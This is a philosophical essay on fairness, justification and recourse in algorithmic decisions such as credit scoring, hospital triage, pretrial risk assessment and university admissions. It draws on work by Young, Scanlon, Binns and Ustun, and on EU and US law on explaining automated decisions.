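American hospitals have used an algorithm to select patients with complex needs for special outpatient programmes. Himmelreich and Lim write in *AI and Structural Injustice* that the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care equally well for black and white patients. But the health system spends less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, so a black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. In the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues that they cite, black patients made up 17.7% of the people selected, when they should have made up more than 46%. Himmelreich and Lim instead describe these figures as the percentages of black patients who got this help and who should have.

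The scores were calibrated for spending, so they pass the one statistical test that Hedden's coin example did not rule out. Vredenburgh's handbook chapter *Fairness* addresses this kind of case. She accepts calibration as a compelling idea of fairness. But a model can become more accurate by exploiting patterns that unjust disadvantage has created, and decisions based on the model may then reinforce those patterns. When fairness and justice conflict, she argues, justice should take priority, since fairness has no value without just background institutions. Her proposals include modelling structural injustice explicitly, separating decision processes from one another, and replacing thresholds with weighted lotteries.

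"No value" seems too strong. The woman with the 75% score can still object when the branch manager waives the threshold for his golf partner, even if her society has unjust institutions, as most do. The women in Broward County whose risk COMPAS overstated can also object, even if the county's schools and housing are unjust. Vredenburgh's argument does support the weaker claim that the more a prediction depends on past injustice, the less its accuracy justifies acting on it.

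Condemning the hospital algorithm may also not require a societal standard. A patient it passed over could object that the hospital judged her on spending rather than on how ill she was, which is a failure of sound grounds. The societal standard becomes necessary when nobody has made that kind of mistake.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the idea of *structural injustice* for such cases. It arises when institutional rules, habits, the distribution of resources and the layout of buildings and roads combine to put some people at an unjust disadvantage, even though most of those involved act acceptably. Himmelreich and Lim retell Young's story of Sandy, a single mother who has to move out because a developer has bought her building. She can't afford anything near her job, so she finds a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car to get to work. Then the new landlord asks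 for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She and her children face homelessness, though everyone she dealt with may have been decent and law-abiding.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) adds an algorithm to a similar story. A technology company has driven up rents in Mandy's city, and her landlord evicts her. Under public pressure, the company arranges low-interest loans and allocates them with an algorithm that meets a standard fairness metric. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice, but rents are as high as before. Kasirzadeh criticizes most fairness metrics for being local, meaning that they assess only how one algorithm distributes its own benefits and mistakes. They don't account for who pushed up the rents or who has the power to bring them down.

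Kasirzadeh wants developers to adopt Young's forward-looking idea of responsibility, which focuses more on who can help change an unjust structure than on who deserves blame for it. Himmelreich and Lim likewise hold that every organisation has some such responsibility, even if it did not create the injustice. This idea fits how structural injustice arises, but it gives organisations little guidance on how much to do. A bank that accepts its share of responsibility for Sandy's city could lower its lending threshold, finance cheap housing or campaign for a change in the law, and the theory doesn't rank these options. The local metric still has some value, since Mandy is better off with the loan than without it.

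### Whether anyone may impose an egalitarian standard

Not everyone accepts *egalitarian* views, which hold that justice requires some kind of equality between people. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* uses this disagreement to object to calling some algorithms biased. In its example, a bank's algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority have less of these because of discrimination in education, housing and work, and the refusals add to racial inequality in wealth.

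1. Anyone who calls an algorithm biased in a law, an official guideline or a campaign is demanding that somebody change it.
2. People may use power to press a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Otherwise they are being authoritarian, as if they demanded that everyone keep the Sabbath.
3. The usual accounts of bias assume that justice is egalitarian and that anyone who contributes to an unjust situation acts wrongly.
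4. People can reasonably reject both assumptions.
5. So nobody may impose those accounts of bias on others.

A disagreement is reasonable only if it persists between well-motivated people who have equally good evidence and reason without mistakes, so the requirement would still permit teaching evolution and some vaccine mandates. When such people disagree, the least demanding of the reasonable theories prevails. The paper proposes instead to call an algorithm biased only when no reasonable person could deny that its users would wrongfully create or deepen an unjust inequality.

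Supporters of Young can accept half of step 4. In Sandy's story, people contribute to an injustice without acting wrongly, which is why Young separates responsibility from blame. Her supporters would still want the bank to do something, so the disagreement is about step 2.

That step is seriously doubtful. Careful people also disagree about whether demands need this kind of justification, so the requirement may fail its own test. It also favours the status quo. The bank's refusals depend on property and contract laws that the state enforces against everyone, including members of the minority who may reasonably reject the distribution those laws protect. It isn't clear why only people who want change should have to meet the higher standard.

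The objection has some force against a regulator that wants to make a private bank lend at a loss for purely egalitarian reasons. It has much less force in the hospital case, where the algorithm missed the sickest patients, which counts as a failure under any theory of justice. The objection concerns only what people may demand of one another, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that the pattern of lending is fair.

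### Families and neighbours

People other than decision subjects have something at stake, contrary to another of the sceptic's assumptions. When a court detains a mother before trial, her children lose her for those weeks whether or not she would have reoffended. Comparing error rates cannot measure the children's loss, because it is the same whether her detention counts as a mistake or a success.

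Such losses also do more damage when they are concentrated in one community. If a county detains 60 parents from 60 neighbourhoods, relatives and friends can probably look after most of the children. If all 60 parents live on the same few streets, many of the people who would have helped are already looking after someone else's children or are in jail themselves. Each defendant might have the same complaint in both cases, but the harm to the community is greater in the second. Narayanan counts this burden on communities against risk prediction as a whole. The burden is separate from any disparity between defendants and from what the state owes each of them, and it would remain even if COMPAS had made as many mistakes about white people as about black people.

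Considering third parties doesn't always favour releasing a defendant. If a released defendant commits another assault, it may well be in their own neighbourhood, and the victim is also a third party. Long unemployment after repeated rejections can also hurt an applicant's household, but if the number of jobs is fixed, hiring that applicant leaves another household without that job.

Some of these people have claims in Broome's sense, and others only have interests. A court acts for the whole public, including the defendant's children, so it arguably owes them a good reason for taking their mother away. A lender owes much less to the refused borrower's brother, who may be worse off because of the refusal but never dealt with the lender. But if ten lenders using the same model refuse loans to half the people on his street, the public has a reason to step in even if no single lender owes him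 anything.

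## Justifiability and who is owed reasons

When ten lenders turn down half a street, the residents may want to know why, and so will the woman with the 75% score. Suppose her debt payments take up 48% of her income. If the lender tells her "your debt ratio lowered your score", it has given her an *explanation*, an account of how the system reached its output. If it adds that a high debt ratio predicts default and that lenders may properly consider it, it has begun a *justification*, which gives reasons why the output, or the use of the system, is right.

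An accurate explanation can make a decision look worse. If a lender refused a loan applicant because of her religion, telling her so would explain the refusal and also show that it was wrong.

### What an explanation contains

A complex model doesn't show why it gave an applicant her score, so lenders use a second calculation to divide the score among the facts about her. One common method, SHAP, comes from game theory. Say the average applicant scores 85%, and two facts bring this applicant down to 75%, her debt ratio and her short credit history. Adding the debt ratio first takes off 8 points, and adding the credit history then takes off 2 more. In the other order, the credit history takes off 4 and the debt ratio 6. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 7 of the 10 points to her debt ratio and 3 to her credit history.

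Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, doubt that such figures explain much, because they approximate the model's behaviour for one person without revealing how the model works. LIME, another popular method, fits a straight-line formula to the model's behaviour near one applicant. A straight line can follow a curve closely only near a single point, so the formula that fits this woman may be wrong for the next applicant.

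Even perfectly accurate figures wouldn't justify refusing an applicant. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* that an applicant who learns her income was below a threshold can still question the threshold.

*Argumentation and explanation in the law* holds that a justification and what it calls a rational explanation have the same content but different purposes. A judge who writes that a contract is void because someone signed it under threat is justifying her ruling, while a student who repeats her reasoning in an essay is explaining it and may think she was wrong. Similarly, a loan officer who tells a rejected applicant that head office considers debt ratios a fair basis for refusal has only explained the policy. Justifying it requires someone at the lender to endorse those reasons.

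### Appealing to a norm outside the system

In *Beyond explainability* (2022), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish explanations from justifications by what they refer to. As Tajouri and colleagues summarise it, an explanation is descriptive and provides knowledge about the system, while a justification is normative and judges the outcome by a standard outside the system, such as a law or an ethical principle.

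This rules out circular answers. "We refused you because you scored below 80%, and we refuse everyone below 80%" refers only to the lender's own procedure. In Tajouri and colleagues' example of a non-circular answer, a lender tells an applicant that his debt ratio exceeds the 45% limit in its credit policy, which it bases on national rules against excessive debt. When he replies that he has just got a permanent job, the lender answers that the limit protects borrowers and must apply equally to everyone.

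The weakness of the account is that the norm, or its use in a particular case, may itself need justifying. The applicant can ask why the limit is 45%, or whether a rule meant to protect people from unstable finances should apply to someone whose finances have just become stable. Tajouri and colleagues object that a justification doesn't strictly need an outside norm, and that it should seek the recipient's reasoned acceptance through argument. But acceptance is also an unreliable test. They describe a company that rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Some applicants might accept that reason, although the real purpose could be to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. A lender needs some standard besides its own score, but it must also show that the standard is good, fits the case, and actually governs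 its decisions.

### Trust without understanding

Babic and colleagues argue that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody understands it. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John thinks he may have a blood-borne disease and donates blood to get it tested. His wish to find out explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting other patients at risk. Babic and colleagues argue that tools like SHAP and LIME are meant to provide something like a motivating reason but fail to, whereas people can give normative reasons for an output without looking inside the model.

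Two examples support the claim that trust and understanding don't always go together. Doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because they trust the trials and the regulators. Conversely, an organ-allocation rule might be fully transparent and sensible except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Understanding that rule would destroy trust in it. Babic and colleagues also compare reviewing an AI decision to hearing an appeal, in which the higher court assesses the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to work out what actually motivated the judge.

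Babic and colleagues apply the idea to a queue for kidneys. Fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, occupy the first 50 places, and fifty healthier black patients in their twenties occupy the rest. Tom, one of the black patients, is 57th. A SHAP calculation would not help him much. He needs to know whether need, expected benefit and equal treatment support the order, and it is hard to see how they could. A defender of the order might still say that coin flips determined every place, but Babic and colleagues think chance is a poor way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances.

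The best objection comes from the sports car example. Suppose an opaque model had the same defect, so that driving a red sports car affected where a patient was placed. Few patients drive red sports cars, so the overall results would look fine, and the hospital could give a respectable medical reason for almost every placement. To find the problem, someone would have to change the car in a patient's record and run the model again. That test doesn't require a full understanding of the model, so a modest version of the argument still holds. But good reasons for the outputs aren't enough without evidence about what influences them.

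The appeal analogy has a similar limit. Babic and colleagues concede that a bribe would matter to a higher court but treat this as an extreme exception. Motives are often central in discrimination cases, however. An employer that rejects an applicant because of her race acts unlawfully even if it later finds a gap in her qualifications that would have justified the rejection.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

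A stronger view is that justification makes transparency unnecessary. Models usually work with proxies for what matters, so seeing how a model reached its output may not reveal whether the output is right. For example, a complete account of the hospital algorithm that selected patients by predicted spending would show how it predicted spending, but not whether a hospital should select patients that way. On this view, an organisation would do better to pair its opaque model with a second one that writes an argument for each recommendation, and have a person check the argument before deciding. If the recommendation was wrong, its argument would probably contain a false claim or a bad inference that the person could catch.

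The obvious worry is that the stated reasons may be rationalisations. Suppose an opaque model in effect allows debt-to-income ratios up to 50% for group A but only 40% for group B. The lender refuses a woman from group B with a ratio of 48%, explaining that debts above 40% of income are risky. It approves a man from group A with the same ratio and records that debts below 50% are manageable. Each reason is plausible on its own, and neither applicant can tell that the other group faces a different limit.

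Defenders can reply that an auditor who compared the two files would notice the inconsistency without examining the model's internals. That works here, but the inconsistency would be harder to notice if the second model's explanations included the woman's debts and the man's ten years in the same job. Both facts might be true and relevant even though group membership caused the different treatment. The auditor would then have to compare many decisions, or change the group in the records and run the model on them again.

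A reason given after a decision can still justify it if the organisation is bound by that reason. The lender must be ready to apply the same reason to everyone, and to reverse the refusal if the reason turns out to be false. Without that commitment, the reason the second model produces is only a plausible excuse and does not justify the refusal.

The hospital example also shows that some transparency remains useful. Critics could not object to selecting patients by spending until they knew that the model predicted spending. The hospital can disclose this fact about the system's design however complex the calculations are.

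### Reasons that others could reject

Several philosophers have tried to say what makes a reason good enough to offer someone who loses out from a decision. Under T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a general basis for how people behave. To see whether someone can reasonably reject a rule, we compare their objection with the objections other individuals would have to the alternatives. We don't add up many people's small objections to outweigh one person's large one.

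The lender denies the woman a loan because of its 80% threshold. If it approved 100 people like her, it would expect to lose 250, which it could recover by charging 5,000 other borrowers 0.05 each. None of those borrowers has an objection as serious as hers if she needs the money for her education. This seems to favour a lower threshold, but the same comparison then applies to people with 74%, 73% and so on, and each step raises the charge until another borrower can object as strongly as the next applicant. The lender's owners may also deny that they have any duty to fund her education. Contractualism therefore requires the lender to consider what is at stake for her, but does not determine what the threshold should be.

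Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks which beliefs a justification may rely on. A bank might defend its credit scores by citing the past success of its methods, the scientific rigour of its tests or even divine providence, and a refused customer might reject any of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, anyone with unusual views can object to even the most accurate and responsible system.

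His answer is *public reason*, the idea that rules must be justified in terms that all reasonable people could accept. The objection to imposing egalitarian accounts of bias used a similar test against an algorithm's critics. Binns applies public reason mainly to the organisations that use algorithms, but he notes that it also limits complaints. If landlords used to favour a tenant because of his religion, he can't object when a new scoring system removes that advantage.

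Public reason is better at excluding bad justifications than at choosing between good ones. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe and ProPublica each relied on an idea of fairness that reasonable people can accept, but a county can't fully satisfy both. Binns doesn't specify what the shared principles are, and he expects people to keep disagreeing about them. He also accepts that governments may have to meet a stricter test than private companies.

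### What is enough for each group

A justification is sufficient for a decision subject if it gives her reasons she can assess, even if they don't persuade her. A refused loan applicant, for example, needs to know which facts the lender used, what standard it applied to them and why that standard is a proper basis for refusing people.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, imagine a person who accepts an algorithm as a whole but asks, "why can't you make an exception for me?" They answer that an exception for one person is arbitrary, and that the same exception for everyone who wanted it would defeat the system's purpose. This answer can justify a mistaken refusal. If the system's goals are good, it achieves them well enough, and the lender applies it consistently, then the woman has no complaint merely because she would have repaid. The answer is weaker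 for the man with the new permanent job, because a lender could make an exception for everyone whose income has just become secure, and its loans might be safer as a result.

An implementer needs evidence that the system is valid and that its purpose is lawful. Loi and colleagues list four things to disclose: the system's goals, how its designers made those goals measurable, how well it performs, and proof that the organisation applies it consistently. They want the public to have this information, but an organisation that buys a system needs it first. In their example, a stadium is considering face recognition to keep out terrorists. The system's vendor treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, so it trains the system to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible.

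The stadium's owners could see from this disclosure that the vendor's measure was flawed, without understanding how the software recognises a face. Suppose 50,000 people attend and one is a terrorist. A system that admits everyone classifies 49,999 of them correctly, or 99.998%. A system that stops the terrorist and 50 innocent fans classifies only 99.9% correctly, so it scores lower on the vendor's measure than the system that stops no one.

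Society needs *public reasons*, which defend the policy as a whole in terms that people can debate. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", which used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence against them. Pamuk argues that full technical disclosure mostly empowers the experts who can interpret it. Ordinary citizens need a *system-level justification*, an understandable account of why the government uses the system and how it distributes benefits and burdens. For this policy, that might include what counts as support for terrorism, why the government should punish it by revoking visas, and how many people the tool wrongly identifies. A student would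 still need to know which of her posts the tool had found.

### One text for three readers

The table lists four statements that a lender could include in a single document meant to satisfy everyone, and shows what each reader could do with them. The figures are invented.

| Lender's statement | Applicant | Lender's managers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your debt payments are 48% of your income | Can check it | Can check that staff used the right file | Has no right to see it |
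| You have a 75% chance of repaying, and we lend at 80%, where we break even | Can question the threshold but can't test the estimate | Can compare estimates with past repayments | Can debate the threshold |
| Of past borrowers with debt ratios above 45%, 25% defaulted, against 8% of the rest | Can see why the ratio matters | Can check the records and test for other causes | Can ask whose records the lender used |
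| We refuse 36% of group B and 18% of group A | Learns little about her own case | Can look for a less harmful model | Can demand a reason for the gap |

One text can't serve the applicant, the managers and the public. It would either expose the applicant's finances to the public or leave out the fact she most needs to check. The managers also need many pages of test results, which few applicants would read.

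The justifications given to subjects, implementers and society have to be consistent. If a lender tells an applicant that its approval threshold protects her from debt, tells its managers that it maximises profit and tells the public that it keeps credit affordable, at least one account is probably misleading. The lender could give everyone the same short statement of the system's purpose, its main criteria and the reason for its threshold. It could then add the facts of her own case for the applicant, the test results for managers and the overall pattern of decisions for the public.

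### University places and jobseekers

Tajouri and colleagues apply their account to French university admissions. France used to hold lotteries for some places on crowded courses when applicants had equally good records. Its highest administrative court held in December 2017 that the lotteries had no legal basis, and a new national platform, Parcoursup, replaced the old one in 2018. Universities choose their own criteria, and some rank applicants by hand while others use local algorithms. Regional authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. A single department may also get 500 to 1,000 requests for admission or for reasons, which it often answers with standard letters.

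The paper examines four ways of justifying the results. A technical justification relies on the quality of the algorithm that matches students to places, but applicants wanted advice about which courses to choose. A norm-oriented justification appeals to the law, but many families believed that good students deserved their preferred course. An expressive justification appeals to values the recipient shares, but the ministry praised efficiency, which did not impress parents who found the process dehumanising. A communicative justification would require an exchange of arguments, and staff had little time for that.

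The diagnosis is convincing about the standard letters, but more conversation would not create more places. The head of one psychology department admitted that very good candidates might be turned away, and said that relying on grades was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". That gives the university a reason to use grades, but a rejected student might well ask what it has to do with her. Under the old lotteries, a department could at least tell her honestly that she had been unlucky, as an employer that openly draws names can. In a 2019 survey, a minority of students (27%) called Parcoursup unfair.

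In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) propose a format for justifications that organisations could prepare in advance. They argue that justifications give people the information they need, help them decide whether to accept or challenge a result, and make those who build and run a system think about accountability. A justification should state the norms behind the system, present more than one point of view, invite challenge and suit its audience.

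They illustrate this with the Austrian employment agency's planned system for rating jobseekers' chances of finding work, whose deployment stopped in 2020. One information sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm people. Another lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the system's development.

The first sheet is unusual because an agency that used it would be admitting that its own system might do harm. The second is weaker because an agency can publish principles and then ignore them. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the agency has followed its principles. Neither sheet would show a jobseeker whether her own rating was right. The proposal is a position paper, so it offers no evidence about how jobseekers would respond. The paper also insists that institutions, rather than the individuals affected, should have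 the main responsibility for checking that a system is legitimate.

### What the law requires

European law is stronger on explanation than on justification. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, as *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes. The EU's Court of Justice took a clear position in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

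The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far the result would have changed with different data could be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

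The words "actually applied" exclude a plausible story that someone composes after the decision. However, the right doesn't oblige a company to show that its criteria are good. Tajouri and colleagues add that the GDPR's rules cover only fully automated decisions, which are fairly rare. The court had already narrowed that gap in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

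Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, possibly until December 2027, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

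An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But under the official commentary, it may name a factor without describing how or why it counted against her, such as "length of residence" rather than that she hadn't lived at her address for long enough. The woman with the 75% score could receive a lawful notice naming her debt ratio and still not know whether 48% was too high, what the lender would have accepted or why it used the ratio.

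## Recourse and who bears its costs

*Recourse* is a person's ability to change an unfavourable decision by changing facts about themselves that they can act on. The woman with the 75% score would have recourse if she could find out how much debt she would have to repay to get the loan, and could afford to repay it. She might well care more about this than about why the lender refused her.

### The cheapest change that works

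The idea grew out of work on explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision by describing the closest possible world in which it would have gone the other way. But in that world the applicant might be ten years younger, which gives her nothing to do. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore searched only among changes that a person could make. If *x* is the list of facts about her, *a* is a change to them and *f* is the lender's rule, they look for the *a* that

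minimises cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

where *A*(*x*) is the set of changes open to someone in her position. She can go from five credit cards to three, but she can't grow younger or give back a degree. Their method works for models that add up weighted facts, and it is exhaustive, so if it finds nothing, she has no recourse. That conclusion is only as good as someone's judgement about what belongs in *A*(*x*).

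Suppose the lender's model adds up its weights in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). To move from a 75% chance of repaying (odds of 3 to 1) to 80% (4 to 1), the woman needs to add ln 4 − ln 3 = ln(4/3), or about 0.288. If each 1,000 of debt she repays adds 0.05, she must repay about 5,750. If each further year with her employer adds 0.1, she could instead stay there nearly three more years. Which is easier for her depends on how soon she needs the loan and whether she has the money.

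A lender rarely knows that, so Ustun and colleagues measured cost by how far a person would have to move relative to everyone else. In an audit of models fitted to 30,000 credit card customers, they varied a setting that makes a model use fewer features. This hardly affected accuracy, but the move required of the median person with recourse rose from at least 20 percentiles on some feature to at least 39, and some people lost recourse altogether. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had *ever* defaulted, which nobody can undo. They suggest replacing it with one that records recent defaults. The threshold also matters, because a person who could reach 50% may be unable to reach 80%.

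### What else changes when she acts

The figure of 5,750 assumes that nothing else about her changes. But if she repays from her savings, and the model adds 0.03 for each 1,000 saved, each 1,000 she repays gains her only 0.02, so she would need to repay about 14,400.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, built such side effects into the definition of recourse. They look for the least demanding set of actions, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change. In their example, someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 applies to a lender that requires salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000, and falls $25,000 short. A method that treats salary and savings as independent would recommend earning $25,000 more or saving $5,000 more. But if people in this position save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 in savings,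 which counts for another $15,000, so the raise alone is enough.

Here the causal advice is easier to follow, and advice that ignores causes can fail even when someone follows it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a man whose lender tells him to increase his income. He moves to a better-paid job, but this resets his length of employment, which the model also uses, and the lender refuses him again.

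Somebody has to supply the causal model, and it may be wrong. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) shows that the resulting advice may then demand more of her than necessary or not work at all. Most methods also predict what the lender would have decided if the same person, at the same moment, had owed less. But the woman will apply again months later, when her rent may have risen or her hours fallen. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) therefore treats recourse as two decisions about one person, with some hidden circumstances carried over and others drawn afresh. Its method can estimate the effects of recourse better with records of people before and after they acted, which a lender could collect from those who apply twice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds limits specific to each person, since a change that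 is possible in general may be impossible for her.

### Whether the lender owes her recourse

In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that recourse is a fundamental good for anyone living among algorithms and bureaucracies. They note that people make long plans in which each step depends on the last. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a job and the job to support a family, so one refusal can undo the whole plan. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences said they had lost their jobs. Such planning makes little sense without some assurance that people can put things right when a step fails.

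To have that assurance, she must be able to expect that she could reverse bad decisions in general, including ones that are never made, so a single reversal isn't enough. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a *robust* good, which delivers a benefit across a range of possible circumstances. Friendship is one such good, because a friend would still take your side if it became inconvenient. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also offer an argument for followers of Kant, who ground human dignity partly in the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. People can't exercise that capacity over the long term if they have no idea what would change an official decision.

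This is a good argument that recourse is valuable, but it's less clear that this particular lender has to provide it. A city with cheap housing, good buses and plenty of other lenders might protect her plans better. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate the complaint that recourse distracts from such reforms and gives struggling people another task. They answer that society can pursue both, and that recourse already exists but is badly distributed, since the rich pay lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled and the well-connected get their children into university. Those examples could equally support taking some recourse away from the rich. It seems easier to defend the smaller claim that a lender should tell her what would change its answer, if it knows.

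Barocas and colleagues think that even this is harder than it looks. Suppose a man could qualify for a loan by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he should wait. If he needs a job with better health insurance, waiting is bad advice. To respect his autonomy by giving advice that suits him, the lender would have to invade his privacy by learning about his health, his family and his plans.

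They also object that choosing the advice gives the lender a new kind of power. The lender could steer an applicant towards changes that would get her a high-interest loan and never mention those that would get her a cheaper one. Advice about what she can change may also hide that the decision depended mostly on something she can't. She would then blame herself for a refusal she might have had grounds to challenge. Offering her many options would help, but enough of them would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

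Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have panels of experts and affected people decide which changes count as realistic. This would remove some of the guesswork, but the lender would still have an interest in selling the more expensive loan. A regulator could at least require the lender to ask the applicant which interest rate she wants before advising her.

### A better score and a better borrower

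The woman repays 5,750 and her score rises to 80%. Whether this benefits the lender depends on what happened to her actual chance of repaying the new loan.

| Effect on her real chance of repaying | Real chance | Lender's average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | Loses 2.5 |
| Half the rise in log-odds is real | 77.6% | Loses 1.2 |
| All of it is real | 80% | Breaks even |

The case in the first row could happen if she borrowed the 5,750 from her brother, because his loan wouldn't be on her credit file and she would still owe as much as before. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* describes such advice, which changes the decision without improving the underlying facts, as a recommendation to fool the predictor, and proposes giving only advice that leads to real improvement.

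Even in the last row, the lender gains nothing. It would prefer that she aim for 85%, where it expects to earn 2.5, but she would have to repay about 12,700 to get there. The advice that costs her the least is therefore also the least profitable advice the lender could accept.

*Gaming* usually means changing the score without changing the facts it is supposed to measure, as when an applicant hides her debts. The word fits badly when someone has openly done what the lender advised, so *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) avoids it. Sometimes even deliberate manipulation seems justified. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention black jobseekers who change their names so that employers will take their CVs seriously. The employer is at fault in this case, because the name shouldn't affect the decision.

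A lender can reduce the problem by giving more weight to facts that cause repayment. If people open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores, the accounts stop predicting repayment, the lender has to retrain its model, and its earlier advice becomes useless. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulate this cycle until retraining no longer changes the model. On real and partly synthetic credit data, models trained to take causes into account gave people less reason to manipulate facts that don't affect repayment. Their proof that the cycle settles down applies only to simple additive models and assumes that people don't react too strongly to the advice.

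Fokkema and colleagues showed that recourse can lead to more mistakes even when applicants really improve. Take 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying, and a lender that requires at least a 50% chance. It refuses them all and is wrong about roughly 10. If all 100 follow its advice and actually reach 50%, it lends to them all and about 50 default. If only their scores improve, about 90 default. The advice moves people to the threshold, where predictions are least certain. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the original classifier was as accurate as possible, the expected number of mistakes always goes up. In their experiments it usually did. On census data, one kind of model's error rate rose from 21% to 30%, although another's fell from 15% to 5%. They conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial and needs rethinking.

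Counting only mistakes makes the case of real improvement look worse than it is. If the lender breaks even at a 50% repayment rate, it expects to make nothing from the 100 applicants either way, but about 50 of them now get loans and repay them. The other 50 default, which may ruin some of them. Whether this is better overall depends on how much a loan helps and how much a default hurts. Fokkema and colleagues' measure leaves out both, along with the effort of following the advice.

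### The price of guarding against gaming

A lender that expects applicants to adapt can raise its threshold in advance. If repaying debt has no effect on anyone's real chances, and applicants will repay up to 5,750 to get a loan, the lender can offset these repayments by requiring a score of 84.2%. People whose real chance is 80% can just reach that score by repaying 5,750, but the woman only reaches 80%. The same people can get loans as if nobody had adapted, but those whose real chance is between 80% and 84.2% must first repay up to 5,750. Any of them who can't afford to do so lose loans they would have got before the threshold rose.

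Fokkema and colleagues prove a general version of this. When recourse raises people's scores without making them more likely to repay, and the lender can adjust its rule to compensate, accuracy stays the same and everyone has more work to do. If paying off debt does make people more likely to repay a new loan, the adjustment does some good, but the lender gets much of the benefit. A borrower who would have qualified with an 80% chance of repaying now needs an 84.2% chance, which raises the lender's expected profit on the loan from zero to about 2.1.

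Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) did the original work on this trade-off in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define *social burden* as the average cost to people who deserve a favourable decision of getting one. Under fairly general assumptions about costs, they prove that when an institution raises its threshold to be more accurate against strategic applicants, it also raises the social burden. In their model, effort never makes an applicant a better risk, so all of it is wasted. They think an institution should often settle somewhere between ignoring gaming and fighting it as hard as accuracy warrants. A disaster relief agency, for instance, loses money to false claims, but the people who need help are in no position to improve their applications.

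### Unequal costs

Raising the score needed to qualify for credit also burdens some applicants more than others. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the threshold therefore widened the gap between what creditworthy black and white applicants would have to do to qualify, assuming that each extra point takes everyone the same effort. The effort probably varies. For example, someone who can save 1,000 a month will have 5,750 in six months, while someone who can save 250 will need almost two years. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes judging recourse by the capability approach, a theory that assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. By that standard, the two savers have very different recourse even though the lender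 gives them the same advice.

Training data can itself make recourse harder for some groups. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35. Under the first, the median refused young adult had to move at least 14 percentiles on some feature to qualify. Under the second, it was at least 66 percentiles, a change few people could make. In a smaller German dataset, the change needed to qualify also differed between men and women with similar predicted risks, although the model did not use sex.

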